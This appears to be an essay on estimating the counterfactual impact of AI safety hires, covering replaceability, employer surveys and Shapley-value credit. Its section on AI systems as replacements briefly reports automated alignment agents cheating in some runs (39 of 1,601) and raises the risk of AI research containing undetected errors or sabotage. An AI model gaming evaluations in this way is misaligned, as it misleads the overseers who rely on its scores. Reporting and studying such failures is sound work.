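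All these studies concern people at or near the top of mature sciences. A senior safety researcher may have only a few years' experience and one or two well-known papers. Others may be able to reach that level fairly soon, but only if someone has time to train them.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. John Schulman, another co-founder, took charge of alignment research.

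Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar work, and Sutskever co-founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, in June. OpenAI had made Schulman the new leader of its alignment research, but it no longer had the team, and Schulman left for Anthropic in August.

The field lost much less. The team had planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that could do alignment research itself, and Anthropic, a competitor, later pursued the same idea. The introduction to Anthropic's 2026 study of automated alignment researchers cites Leike and Sutskever's 2023 proposal.

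The same disagreement may have caused both the leaders' departures and OpenAI's decision to close the team, so the closure doesn't show that the leaders were irreplaceable. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. A company with different priorities might have kept the team under Schulman. The two leaders also left together, so the effects of losing each one can't be separated, and OpenAI had no similar team whose leaders stayed for comparison.

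An estimate of Leike's impact at Anthropic would also have to subtract what the company would have done without him, including the work of anyone it would have hired instead. The case shows that a senior researcher's work can move with them, but not how much research the field gained or lost.

### AI systems as replacements

The people MATS Research interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years. They also expected research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems to become more valuable. Senior engineers already got more out of AI coding tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while juniors often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. If this pattern continued, Ben would become easier to replace and Elena harder.

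Results from August 2026 support the first half of this prediction but raise doubts about the second. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested AI agents on ten known problems in language models, including deception, flattery and fabricated information. According to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, chose a training method, generated data and trained a model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the result. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours, using each score to plan the next attempt.

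For each problem, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score the agents closed. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of it. They improved results on a test the agents had not seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety wrote 30 proposals, spending up to eight hours on each. Their methods did worse than the AI agents' best methods. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* put the cost at about $4 an hour for the agents' computing and $150 an hour for a human researcher.

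More surprisingly, giving the agents human ideas as a starting point did not improve their performance. The researchers took this as a sign that current agents may not need direction from experienced people. Employers had expected direction to become the most valuable thing a senior researcher could offer.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage, however, because they made many attempts and kept the best, while the humans had one attempt and could not revise their proposals. According to Diario TI, the researchers warned against treating it as a direct comparison of human and AI scientific ability. The agents were also choosing methods for problems that people had already defined and learned to measure. Deciding which problems are worth measuring is a large part of research taste, and the experiment didn't test it. In 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), later checks found behaviour that the researchers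 considered cheating.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment from April 2026 that shows why good scores can mislead. The task was to use a weaker model to train a stronger one, a set-up that OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced in 2023. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the stronger model's potential in seven days. Nine Claude agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, the improvement was not statistically significant.

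By August, the agents were doing better on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the one it chose closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the commercial version. That is a large advance in four months, though only on failures the audit could detect.

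Experienced researchers may still be essential for work that cannot be reliably scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vaguely defined and hard to check. AI systems doing this research could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither they nor humans notice, even if they were not trying to sabotage it. A laboratory would then be confident that an unsafe new system was safe. A senior researcher who catches such an error could prevent great harm, but the argument also implies that senior researchers would sometimes miss such errors.

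There is also some evidence that agents are weaker at open-ended research. Clubic describes a study, published in August 2026 and co-written by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, in which agents gave up promising lines of work too early and ignored outside feedback. The study covered only two papers written by agents, and its design involved some subjective choices. Because agents are also improving quickly, the study is a weak basis for predicting what they will be unable to do in a few years.

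Elena's impact would depend largely on whether the agents needed her. Suppose agents could do 300 units of research a year at her laboratory, so it no longer had a reason to open the three junior posts. If someone had to choose the agents' problems and check their results, and only Elena could do it, those 300 units would depend on her, and with 60 units of her own research her impact would be 360. If the agents could work just as well without her, she would spend all her time on her own research and add 100 units, assuming the agents couldn't do that work too.

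In both cases Ben, Cara and Dan would lose the jobs where they might have learned to supervise. If supervisors were still needed, a laboratory that replaced its junior staff with agents would eventually have fewer people who could take over from Elena.

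## How can the estimates be combined for one role?

Ana has to compare the laboratory's offer with whatever else she could do that year. One formula brings the estimates together:

impact = q·v + (1 − q)·(v − r + d) + m − a

- q is the chance that the post would stay empty if she declined.
- v is her own output in the post.
- r is the output of the runner-up, Ben, in the same post.
- d is the net value of the work Ben does elsewhere if she takes the post, after everyone further down the chain has moved.
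- m is the output she adds by supervising others, beyond what they would have produced without her.
- a is the counterfactual impact of her best alternative, compared with doing nothing useful.

If the post would otherwise stay empty, all of v depends on Ana, and Ben doesn't affect the estimate because he would be elsewhere whatever she decided. If the laboratory would otherwise hire Ben, she replaces his output with hers and frees him to do d.

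Suppose q is 0.3, v is 100, r is 90, m is 0 and a is 40. Then:

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (10 + d) − 40 = 0.7d − 3

Her impact is −3 if Ben would do nothing useful elsewhere, 11 if he would do work worth 20 units, and 39 if he would start the project worth 60. She should accept if d is above about 4. But d is the hardest term to observe because it depends on the plans of someone she may never meet and on everyone he displaces in turn.

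The next table shows her impact for different values of q and d.

| Chance of an empty post (q) | d = 0 | d = 20 | d = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | −10 | 30 |
| 0.3 | −3 | 11 | 39 |
| 0.6 | 24 | 32 | 48 |

The chance of an empty post matters less as d rises. If Ben's work elsewhere is worth at least 30 units, Ana should accept even if the laboratory would certainly have hired him. If his work elsewhere is worth nothing, she should accept only if q is above a third.

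She doesn't need to know d exactly, because only its average affects her expected impact. Suppose she thinks d is equally likely to be 0 or 60. Her expected impact is then 18, so she should accept. Finding out d would let her avoid a loss of 3 units half the time, which is worth only 1.5 units on average. But if her alternative were worth 60 units instead of 40, her impact would be either −23 or 19. She would decline without knowing d, and finding out would be worth 9.5 units on average.

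### Mistakes in filling in the terms

One easy mistake is to enter the alternative's direct impact instead of its counterfactual impact. Suppose Ana could produce 80 units at a second group. If she turned that group down, it would hire someone who would produce 70 units there and would otherwise produce 30 elsewhere. The alternative's counterfactual impact is therefore 80 − 70 + 30 = 40. If she entered 80 and followed the formula, she would decline the laboratory's offer for all three values of d.

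Ben might also take the post that Ana gives up. Suppose the laboratory would certainly hire him if she declined, and the second group has no other candidate. Ana would produce 100 units at the laboratory or 80 at the second group, and Ben would produce 90 or 60. If Ana joins the laboratory and Ben joins the second group, they produce 160 units in total. If they swap places, they produce 170. Ana should therefore join the second group, although she would produce more than Ben in either post and more at the laboratory than at the second group.

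The cost of employing someone matters too. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*, published in May 2019, subtracts salary and management time from what a new employee produces. In its example, three candidates would produce $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would use $100,000 of a manager's time, so their net contributions would be $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate's net contribution would be five times the second's, although their output would be 36% higher.

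The manager's supervision time cancels out when Ana is compared with Ben, provided they need the same amount, but not when she is compared with an empty post, which would leave the manager free for other work. If supervising her reduced the manager's own research by 30 units, she would add 70 units compared with an empty post, rather than 100. With d at 20, her impact would fall from 11 to 2.

### A senior post

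For Elena, the senior researcher who could supervise three juniors, m is the largest term. She would produce 60 units of her own research while supervising, and the other candidate, Farid, would produce 50. Farid would do no safety research elsewhere, so d is 0. The juniors would produce 160 units more under her than without a supervisor, but only 30 more than under Farid. If there is a 50% chance that the laboratory would find no other supervisor, m averages 95. Suppose her alternative is solo research worth 100 units that nobody else would do:

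0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 + 95 − 100 = 30

The result would be −65 without the supervision. The chance of an empty post also matters more for Elena than for Ana, because it changes m as well as the value of her own research. Each ten-percentage-point increase in q adds 18 units to Elena's impact and at most 9 to Ana's. Elena should accept if the chance that the laboratory would find no other supervisor is above one third.

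### What employers say a hire is worth

Employers know more than candidates do about v and r, and several surveys have asked them to value their staff in money. An early one, 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), did not make clear whether the donations in its question were one-off or annual, so 80,000 Hours could say only that the median valuation was probably between $77,000 and $307,000.

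Later that year, 80,000 Hours asked leaders in effective altruism a more exact question: how much money would they need to make up for a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for three years? The median answers in *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) were $1 million for a senior hire and $250,000 for a junior one.

A year later the medians had risen to $3 million and $450,000, according to 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018). They came from 27 and 26 people respectively, some from the same organisation. A tenth of the senior valuations were at or below about $380,000 and a tenth were at or above $20 million. The median for senior hires tripled between the two surveys while the average fell slightly, which shows how unstable results from so few people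 can be. The 2018 respondents also rated how much shortages of talent and of funding each held their organisations back, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 2.8 for talent and 1.5 for funding.

One question in the 2018 survey was how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add to the community one person who could get a technical AI safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million. But respondents may have had very different ideas of what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

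None of these figures can be used as v − r. The three-year question was about employees who had already been chosen and trained, and it did not mention a runner-up. It also measured the value of staff in donations, so an organisation that could easily raise money might name a large sum because extra donations were of little use to it. 80,000 Hours thought the estimates were quite likely wrong, since most people seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. It recommended against relying on them in career decisions.

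A later survey came much closer to the terms in the formula. For Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of leaders in effective altruism considered a typical hiring round. They estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much would make up for not filling the post. The averages were:

| Loss to be made up for | Junior post | Senior post |
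|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |

A few very high answers can pull an average above what a typical respondent thinks. By the median ratio, leaving a junior post empty was five times as bad as hiring the second choice, and leaving a senior post empty was four times as bad. If the laboratory would lose 100 units by leaving Ana's post empty, it would therefore lose 20 by hiring Ben, so r would be 80 rather than 90. Ana's impact would then be 7 units higher, and positive even if Ben did nothing useful elsewhere.

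Ben's output is probably closer to Ana's than this suggests. An employer that leaves a post empty saves the salary, so the loss it reports is smaller than the output it goes without, which makes the gap between the two candidates look proportionally larger. Employers may also overrate their ability to tell finalists apart. In the earlier hiring calculation for 100 applicants, Ben's output was about 87.

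The survey is also relevant to q. The median value of hiring the second choice for a junior post, rather than leaving it empty, was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be close to the cost of making a hire. If so, employers might often do better to leave a junior post empty than to hire their second choice, though the survey did not measure how often they leave such posts empty.

Respondents had 30 minutes for the whole survey, some found the questions too difficult, and their valuations typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The organisers had chosen people mainly for their role in decisions about effective altruism's branding and funding, so the results may not apply to an AI laboratory. The two questions in the table cover only the organisation's own loss, so they also leave out d. Respondents also estimated what it would be worth to the whole community for someone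 like a typical hire to join the community, and the averages were about $2 million for a junior person and $7.3 million for a senior one. Those amounts cover a lifetime of work, so subtracting the value of one job from them would not show what the runner-up does next.

### Why high valuations need not mean more hiring

Readers of the 2017 and 2018 surveys asked why organisations that valued staff so highly hired slowly and rejected applicants who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours' *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value*, published in October 2018, gave several reasons. The usual advice to new projects is to hire slowly, because rapid growth makes a team harder to coordinate. The organisations in the survey had fewer than 30 staff each and could train only a few newcomers at a time. One bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. Managers also need a long time to trust a newcomer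 with important tasks, and recruitment takes time from their other valuable work.

Valuing a past hire is different from valuing the next one, because the employer has already paid to find and train the past one. A commenter pointed out that someone considering an offer should use a lower figure, since most of their training is still to come. The person who wrote the survey question replied that an employer has paid perhaps half of the costs by the time it makes an offer, and conceded that asking about past hires had probably been a mistake.

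A high v doesn't imply a high q. Suppose a laboratory can take on five people a year. It may gain a great deal from a better fifth hire and still reject a good sixth candidate. If Ana declined a place, the sixth candidate would get it, so q would be close to zero however much the laboratory valued its staff. Todd's *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* says that a shortage is often a sign that the work needs an unusual combination of skills, in which case most people can't easily help to fill it.

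### What alumni say they would have done

Training programmes ask participants what they would have done without the programme, which is much like the question behind a. MATS, the mentoring programme for new safety researchers, asked the 63 scholars in its winter 2023–24 cohort how they might otherwise have spent the winter. Scholars could choose more than one answer, so the results can't show which alternative each person would have taken.

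MATS has also asked alumni whether their publications depended on the programme. Ryan Kidd, who works there, quoted results from a 2024 report in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Another 10% said the programme had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

The 78% is hard to interpret. If everyone in that group meant there was a 25% chance that the paper would not have existed, MATS was responsible for about 20% of respondents' papers. If they all meant 75%, the figure is about 59%. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reports a response rate of 46%, and alumni who have done well or feel grateful may be more likely to reply. In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suggested that people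 this motivated were the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. By MATS's count, 32 credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from a mentor. The accompanying summary ranks connections and credentials above skills, which doesn't match these counts. Better skills raise v, whereas a stronger résumé may only help someone get a job ahead of an equally good rival. MATS warned that the respondents were disproportionately engaged and successful, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact.

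According to Thomas-Walters, a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. Alumni can say something about the first condition, but even those who answer honestly and accurately usually know little about the second. The nearest thing to evidence on the second condition that Thomas-Walters found was a report by 80,000 Hours of 15 placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. It does not show whom the employers would have hired instead.

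Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing people just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. Both groups should be about equally able, so later differences would mostly reflect the programme. Each programme already has application scores, and many outcomes are public, such as where people work and what they have published. Most cohorts are small, though, so programmes would probably have to pool their data.

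Someone who works with ML4Good, another training programme, objected that a few exceptional participants probably account for most of the impact, and that this comparison would leave them out. When another reader raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional people would also be the most likely to find a job in AI safety without the programme.

Whoever is right about training programmes, Ana needs to know about the people just below the cut-off, because Ben is one of them. A study that followed them would give the first direct evidence on d. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS received about 2,200 applications, took about 600 people to the final stage and made about 120 offers. That leaves roughly 480 people who reached the final stage without getting an offer, whom such a study could follow.

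### What a candidate can find out

Until someone does such a study, Ana has to collect her own evidence. The best time to ask is after she has an offer, when her questions can no longer hurt her chances of getting one.

1. To estimate q, she can ask what the laboratory would do if she declined, and what it did the last time its first choice turned it down. She can also check whether it has advertised the post before.
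2. To estimate r, she can ask how close the decision was and what set the finalists apart, including what each would choose to work on.
3. To estimate d, she can ask whether the runner-up already works on AI safety or has another offer. The laboratory shouldn't reveal who it is, but it may know where the runners-up from earlier rounds are now.
4. To estimate m for a post that involves supervision, she can ask how many people the laboratory would hire if she joined, and who else could supervise them.
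5. To estimate a, she has to put the same questions to her other possible employer.

The laboratory wants her to accept, so it has a reason to exaggerate how badly it needs her. It has less room to exaggerate when asked what happened in earlier rounds than when asked what might happen. Funders could gather better evidence by asking many employers similar questions. In reply to a reader of the audit, Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they make a hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

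### Todd's case for relying on personal fit

Todd doubts that most people should attempt this calculation. In the 2020 conversation with Koehler and colleagues, he said he had kept rough notes on how to analyse replaceability for years without getting them ready to publish. His method was to multiply a person's direct impact by a correction factor that depends on diminishing returns, supply and demand, differences in ability that pay doesn't reflect, and what displaced people do next. He guessed that the average correction for supply and demand alone was 0.5, which Koehler called suspiciously convenient.

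He argued that a correction of about a half is small compared with the other uncertainties in a career decision, such as how much good the organisation does. The correction is also hard to estimate in a particular case, whereas more career capital is clearly better than less. He therefore repeated his 2015 advice to focus on more robust considerations, such as personal fit. Personal fit already partly accounts for replaceability, because someone who suits a job unusually well is more likely to be better at it than the next candidate.

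The formula supports his view when the options are far apart. Before subtracting her alternative, Ana's impact is 37 units if d is 0 and 79 if d is 60. For any d between 0 and 60, she should therefore accept if her alternative is worth less than 37 units and decline if it is worth more than 79. Her own output, which depends on fit, also counts for more per unit than Ben's work elsewhere. Ten more units of her output add 10 to her impact whatever q and d are, while ten more units of his work elsewhere add only 7 when q is 0.3.

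His advice is less useful when the alternative is worth between 37 and 79 units, as Ana's is. She may suit both jobs equally well, and she can't predict her own output precisely either. If she has no strong reason to prefer one job, asking the laboratory a few questions about its runner-up could still change her decision.

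## How does a Shapley share differ from counterfactual credit?

Ana can use the formula for a single role to choose a job, but a funder could not use it to divide the credit for the laboratory's research. Ana accounts for only 10 of the laboratory's 100 units because Ben would replace her, while the laboratory accounts for all 100 because they would be lost without it. These credits add up to 110 units, 10 more than were produced.

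The 10 and the 100 are examples of counterfactual credit, which is counterfactual impact calculated for each contributor to a result. Shapley shares are an alternative measure, and they always add up to the whole. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953), a paper in game theory, the mathematical study of how people's choices affect one another. Hart describes the measure in *Shapley Value* (2008) as an advance evaluation of a player's prospects in a game with several players.

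### Six orders of arrival

Suppose the laboratory, Ana and Ben are added one at a time. Each gets credit for how much adding them increases what the group can produce. Each one's Shapley share is their average credit over every possible order.

Suppose for now that the laboratory can produce nothing without a researcher, and that neither researcher would produce anything elsewhere. The laboratory has one post and gives it to the better researcher present.

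| Order of arrival | Laboratory | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, Ana, Ben | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Laboratory, Ben, Ana | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Ana, laboratory, Ben | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana, Ben, laboratory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory, Ana | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben, Ana, laboratory | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley share (average)** | **65** | **20** | **15** |
| **Counterfactual credit** | **100** | **10** | **0** |

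With more contributors the list of orders soon becomes too long to write out, and a formula gives the same result. Let n be the number of contributors and v(S) the value that a group S could produce by itself. The share of contributor i is:

Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of people in the group, and an exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is what i adds to S. In a sixth of the orders, Ana joins the laboratory alone and adds 100. In a third, she joins the laboratory and Ben and adds 10. She adds nothing to any other group, so her share is 100/6 + 10/3 = 20.

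Ben gets 15 units without being hired because he could have done most of the work. Without him, the laboratory and Ana would need each other equally and get 50 units each. His presence lowers Ana's share by 30. Half of that goes to him and half to the laboratory, which now depends less on her.

Ben's share looks odd once Ana has started work, but less odd before she has answered the offer. If there were a 20% chance that she would decline, having Ben available would be worth 0.2 × 90 = 18 units on average. Those 18 units are also counterfactual credit, calculated before anyone knows whether Ana will accept.

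### The properties behind the formula

Only one way of dividing credit has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the whole result.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- Null player: someone who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the same people take part in two separate projects, each person's share of the two together is the sum of their shares of each.

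The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms because its version of efficiency includes the null player property. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the shares in a particular game even when applied only to games built from that game's parts.

Counterfactual credit has the last three properties but not efficiency, so the case for preferring Shapley shares depends heavily on whether credit needs to add up to the total. A funder dividing a fixed reward needs it to, but Ana may not need this when choosing between two jobs.

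### When Ben has something else to do

Suppose again that Ben has his own project worth 60 units to fall back on, so the total with everyone present is 160 units.

| | Laboratory | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit | 100 | 70 | 60 | 230 |
| Shapley share | 55 | 40 | 65 | 160 |

When Ben had no alternative, Ana's share was twice her counterfactual credit. Now her counterfactual credit is much larger than her share. She gets full counterfactual credit for freeing Ben to do his project, but this raises her share only in the third of orders where she arrives last. If his project is worth x units, for any x up to 90, her counterfactual credit is 10 + x and her share is 20 + x/3. The two are equal when x is 15.

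Ben's share is 65, more than the 60 units he produces, because he could also have filled the post. The laboratory's share falls to 55 because it now adds only 30 units by hiring Ben away from his project.

### Substitutes and complements

Suppose that a post is worth V and that n equally good candidates want it, with nothing useful to do otherwise. If there are at least two of them, each has counterfactual credit of zero. A candidate earns credit only in the orders where the laboratory comes first and that candidate comes second. The laboratory comes first in 1/(n + 1) of the orders, and a given candidate comes next in 1/n of those, so each candidate's share is:

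V / (n(n + 1))

The laboratory gets the remaining n/(n + 1) of the value. For a post worth 100 units:

| Identical candidates | Counterfactual credit of each | Share of each | Laboratory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.3 | 75 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.8 | 87.5 |

Sempere, in *Shapley values*, a 2019 post on measuring impact in effective altruism, used a similar example and suggested that much of the impact of a post belongs to whoever created it. (The shares it gives for seven applicants, 85.71 for the organisation and 2.38 for each applicant, are actually those for six.)

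Counterfactual credit depends on whether researchers are substitutes, who can each do the other's part, or complements, who are each needed for the result. Suppose that any one of five researchers could prove a theorem worth 100 units. If one were absent, another would prove it, so each has counterfactual credit of 0. If the proof instead needs all five, each has counterfactual credit of 100, because there would be no theorem without that person.

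| n researchers | Counterfactual credit of each | Sum of counterfactual credit | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | V/n |
| All are essential | V | nV | V/n |

Counterfactual credit can therefore add up to much less or much more than the value of the result, V. The Shapley shares add up to V in both cases, but they are also identical, so a manager who knew only that each researcher had a share of 20 could not tell whether losing one would leave the result intact or prevent it entirely.

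Sempere's example of substitutes is the invention of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each has no counterfactual credit but a Shapley share of one half. To show that the same applies to harm, Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely. Only the first release does damage, totalling 10 million units. No single person makes a difference, but each has a share of −1 million. This is one answer to people who excuse harmful work by saying that somebody else would have done it.

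### Sempere's case for using shares

Sempere wanted to use Shapley shares to guide decisions as well as to divide credit. Sempere's argument in the post is that people who try to maximise their own counterfactual credit can produce worse results than people who try to maximise their Shapley shares.

In an example from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each to donate. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of value. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each has counterfactual credit for all 15 units, because neither could have funded it alone. If they fund Q and R separately, each has credit for 10. Donors seeking the most counterfactual credit would seem to prefer P, although Q and R together produce 20 units. Each donor's Shapley share is 7.5 units if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, so seeking the larger share leads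 them to the better plan.

Counterfactual credit can also lead a larger group to choose the less valuable option. Suppose twenty people could either work together on a project worth 100 units, in which each is indispensable, or each do separate work worth 10. The joint project offers each person 100 units of counterfactual credit but a Shapley share of only 5. If all twenty compared shares, they would choose the separate work and produce 200 units in total. Sempere also gave an informal proof that people who each maximise their share per dollar will together spend their money most cost-effectively.

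These examples depend on what the others would do. Alice gets 15 units of credit for funding P only if Bob would still put $1,000 into P after she withdrew, even though the project could no longer go ahead. If he would fund R instead, Alice adds only 5 units by joining him in P and 10 by funding Q, so her counterfactual impact, properly calculated, is also greater if she funds Q.

### Ord's objection

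The philosopher Toby Ord replied in a comment that Shapley shares work best when everyone is deciding together. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to P, Alice can complete P and add 15 units, or fund Q and add 10. Her share of P is still 7.5, so a simple comparison of shares would lead her to fund Q and add 5 fewer units than she could have.

Ord suggested treating a commitment like Bob's as a fixed part of the situation and calculating shares only among people whose decisions are still "live". A decision may not be live even if it has not been made yet. If Alice knows that Bob will support P for family reasons whatever she does, she should support it too. With Bob's choice fixed, she is the only contributor left, and her share equals her counterfactual credit.

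Another commenter pointed out that a naive share can also credit someone for work that would happen anyway. In the commenter's example, a donor can give $5,000 to a project that saves three lives or to one that saves one life and has no other funder. If the donor doesn't fund the first project, another donor is 99.9% certain to do so, and extra money would not save more lives. Splitting the credit equally gives the donor 1.5 lives for the first project and 1 for the second, even though the first gift almost certainly changes nothing.

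Ana would make both kinds of error if she compared her share at the laboratory with what she could do alone. In the original example, where Ben has no project, she would choose the laboratory if she could do 15 units of work alone, because her share there is 20. But if she declined, Ben would produce 90 units there and she would produce 15, for a total of 105 rather than 100. In the example where Ben has his project, she would decline if she could do 50 units alone, because her share is 40. Ben would then work at the laboratory, and the total would be 140 units rather than 160. Comparing her counterfactual impact at the laboratory with what she could do alone gives the right answer both times, since her impact is 10 units in the first example, which is less than 15, and 70 in the second, which is more than 50.

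### Parfit's rescue missions

Ord recommended Parfit's (1984) older discussion of the same problem in *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit criticises what he calls the Share-of-the-Total View, on which each member of a group does an equal part of the good the group does together.

In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, flood water threatens a hundred trapped miners, and it takes four people standing on a platform to raise the lift and save them all. Four people besides you are ready to go, and you could either join them or save ten other people by yourself. If you join, five of you save a hundred people, so your share is 20 lives. On this view you should join, because 20 is more than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, so your joining would save no one else, and the ten people would die.

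In the Second Rescue Mission, the view leads to the opposite error. Only four people can help, all four are needed to save the hundred, and you could instead save fifty others by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue is 25, so the view implies that you should save the fifty, although joining would save twice as many.

Parfit tried to repair the view by counting a person's effect on everyone else's share. In the first mission, joining lowers the other four people's shares from 25 to 20 each, and this total loss of 20 cancels your own share of 20. In the second, joining raises three people's shares from 0 to 25 each, and adding this 75 to your own 25 gives a hundred. But the result is no longer a share, because each of the four rescuers now gets credit for saving all hundred people. Parfit concluded that people should instead ask which act would lead to the most lives being saved.

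The same correction works for Ana. In the original example, her share is 20. Without her, the total would be 90, and the laboratory and Ben would each have 45. Her presence raises the laboratory's share by 20, to 65, and lowers Ben's by 30, to 15. Adding these changes to her own share gives 20 + 20 − 30 = 10, which is her counterfactual credit. This always works because shares add up to the total, so the changes in everyone's shares add up to the change in the total.

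Parfit also described a choice much like those that replaceability raises. You can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and you know that someone else will save the life if you do not. He thought you should save the arm. Ordinary speech would credit you with a greater benefit for saving the life, but he thought that was the wrong sense of benefit for deciding what to do.

Chappell (2021) agrees in *Parfit's Ethics* that dividing the result by the number of people in the group adds nothing to the moral assessment. The relevant comparisons are 110 lives against 100 in the first mission and 100 against 50 in the second.

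Counterfactual reasoning has a difficulty too. In Parfit's Third Rescue Mission, five people together save a hundred others by standing on a platform, but four would have been enough, so none of the five individually makes a difference. Parfit argued in 1984 that people must sometimes consider the effects of what a group does together as well as the effects of single acts. Four years later he changed his mind in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), which says that appealing to the effects of what a group does together is never necessary.

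### Sempere's answers

Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, replied that Shapley values handle the rescue cases correctly if the calculation includes the alternatives. In the first mission, for example, a group of fewer than four that includes you can still save ten people, because you can go off alone. With Sempere's inputs, the right act gives you the larger share in both missions. In the first, your share is 28 lives if you save the ten and 26 if you join the others. In the second, it is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you don't.

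The method identifies the better act because it compares totals. It keeps the value of every smaller group fixed, changes only what everyone achieves together, and divides any increase in that total equally. Saving the ten raises the total from 100 to 110, so each of the five people gets credit for two more lives. Someone who knew the totals would already know which act was better without calculating a share.

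In the third mission, Sempere gives a fifth of the credit to each of five people who see the chance to help at the same time. If four people act first and the fifth comes only after seeing them, each of the four gets a quarter and the fifth gets nothing. The fifth person adds nothing to any group because they would never have come to complete a group of three.

Sempere answered the case of the prior commitment by drawing on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Ord seemed to judge Alice's choice by what it would cause, given what Bob had already done. Sempere prefers theories that judge a general policy, including how other people will act if they expect it. If Bob knows that Alice will treat his commitments as fixed, he can commit to P first and draw her money away from Q. The world then gets 15 units instead of the 20 that Q and R would have produced. Sempere suggested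 that people state whose decisions they regard as still open, since the answer depends on their decision theory. He accepted that every such theory has some uncomfortable results.

This concern is reasonable for two large funders who watch each other every year, but it is much weaker for Ana. Ben did not apply to the laboratory to influence her choice, and he will probably never learn how she made it, so she can treat his plans as something to predict.

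### Three teams and one vaccine

David Manheim extended Sempere's argument in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. Suppose three teams are developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A team makes the difference only if it succeeds and the other two fail, a 12.5% chance. The teams' counterfactual credit adds up to 37.5% of the vaccine's value, although the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. Manheim objected that teams relying on counterfactual credit would underestimate the value of their work. Each team's Shapley share is about 29%.

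Toby Crisford replied in the comments that 12.5% is correct if the other two teams will certainly go ahead. If they might stop, each team has to estimate how likely that is. Better still, teams with the same goal can talk to each other and decide how many should proceed.

Crisford gave an example in which a vaccine is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. The expected net gain is 2 units with one team or two, but only 1 with three. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, corrected Crisford's first calculation of the shares, which gave each of the three teams a third of a unit after costs. Crisford pointed out that this is still positive, so all three would go ahead even though the group would gain more with fewer teams. Grilo answered that a positive share shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that each team should also consider its other options.

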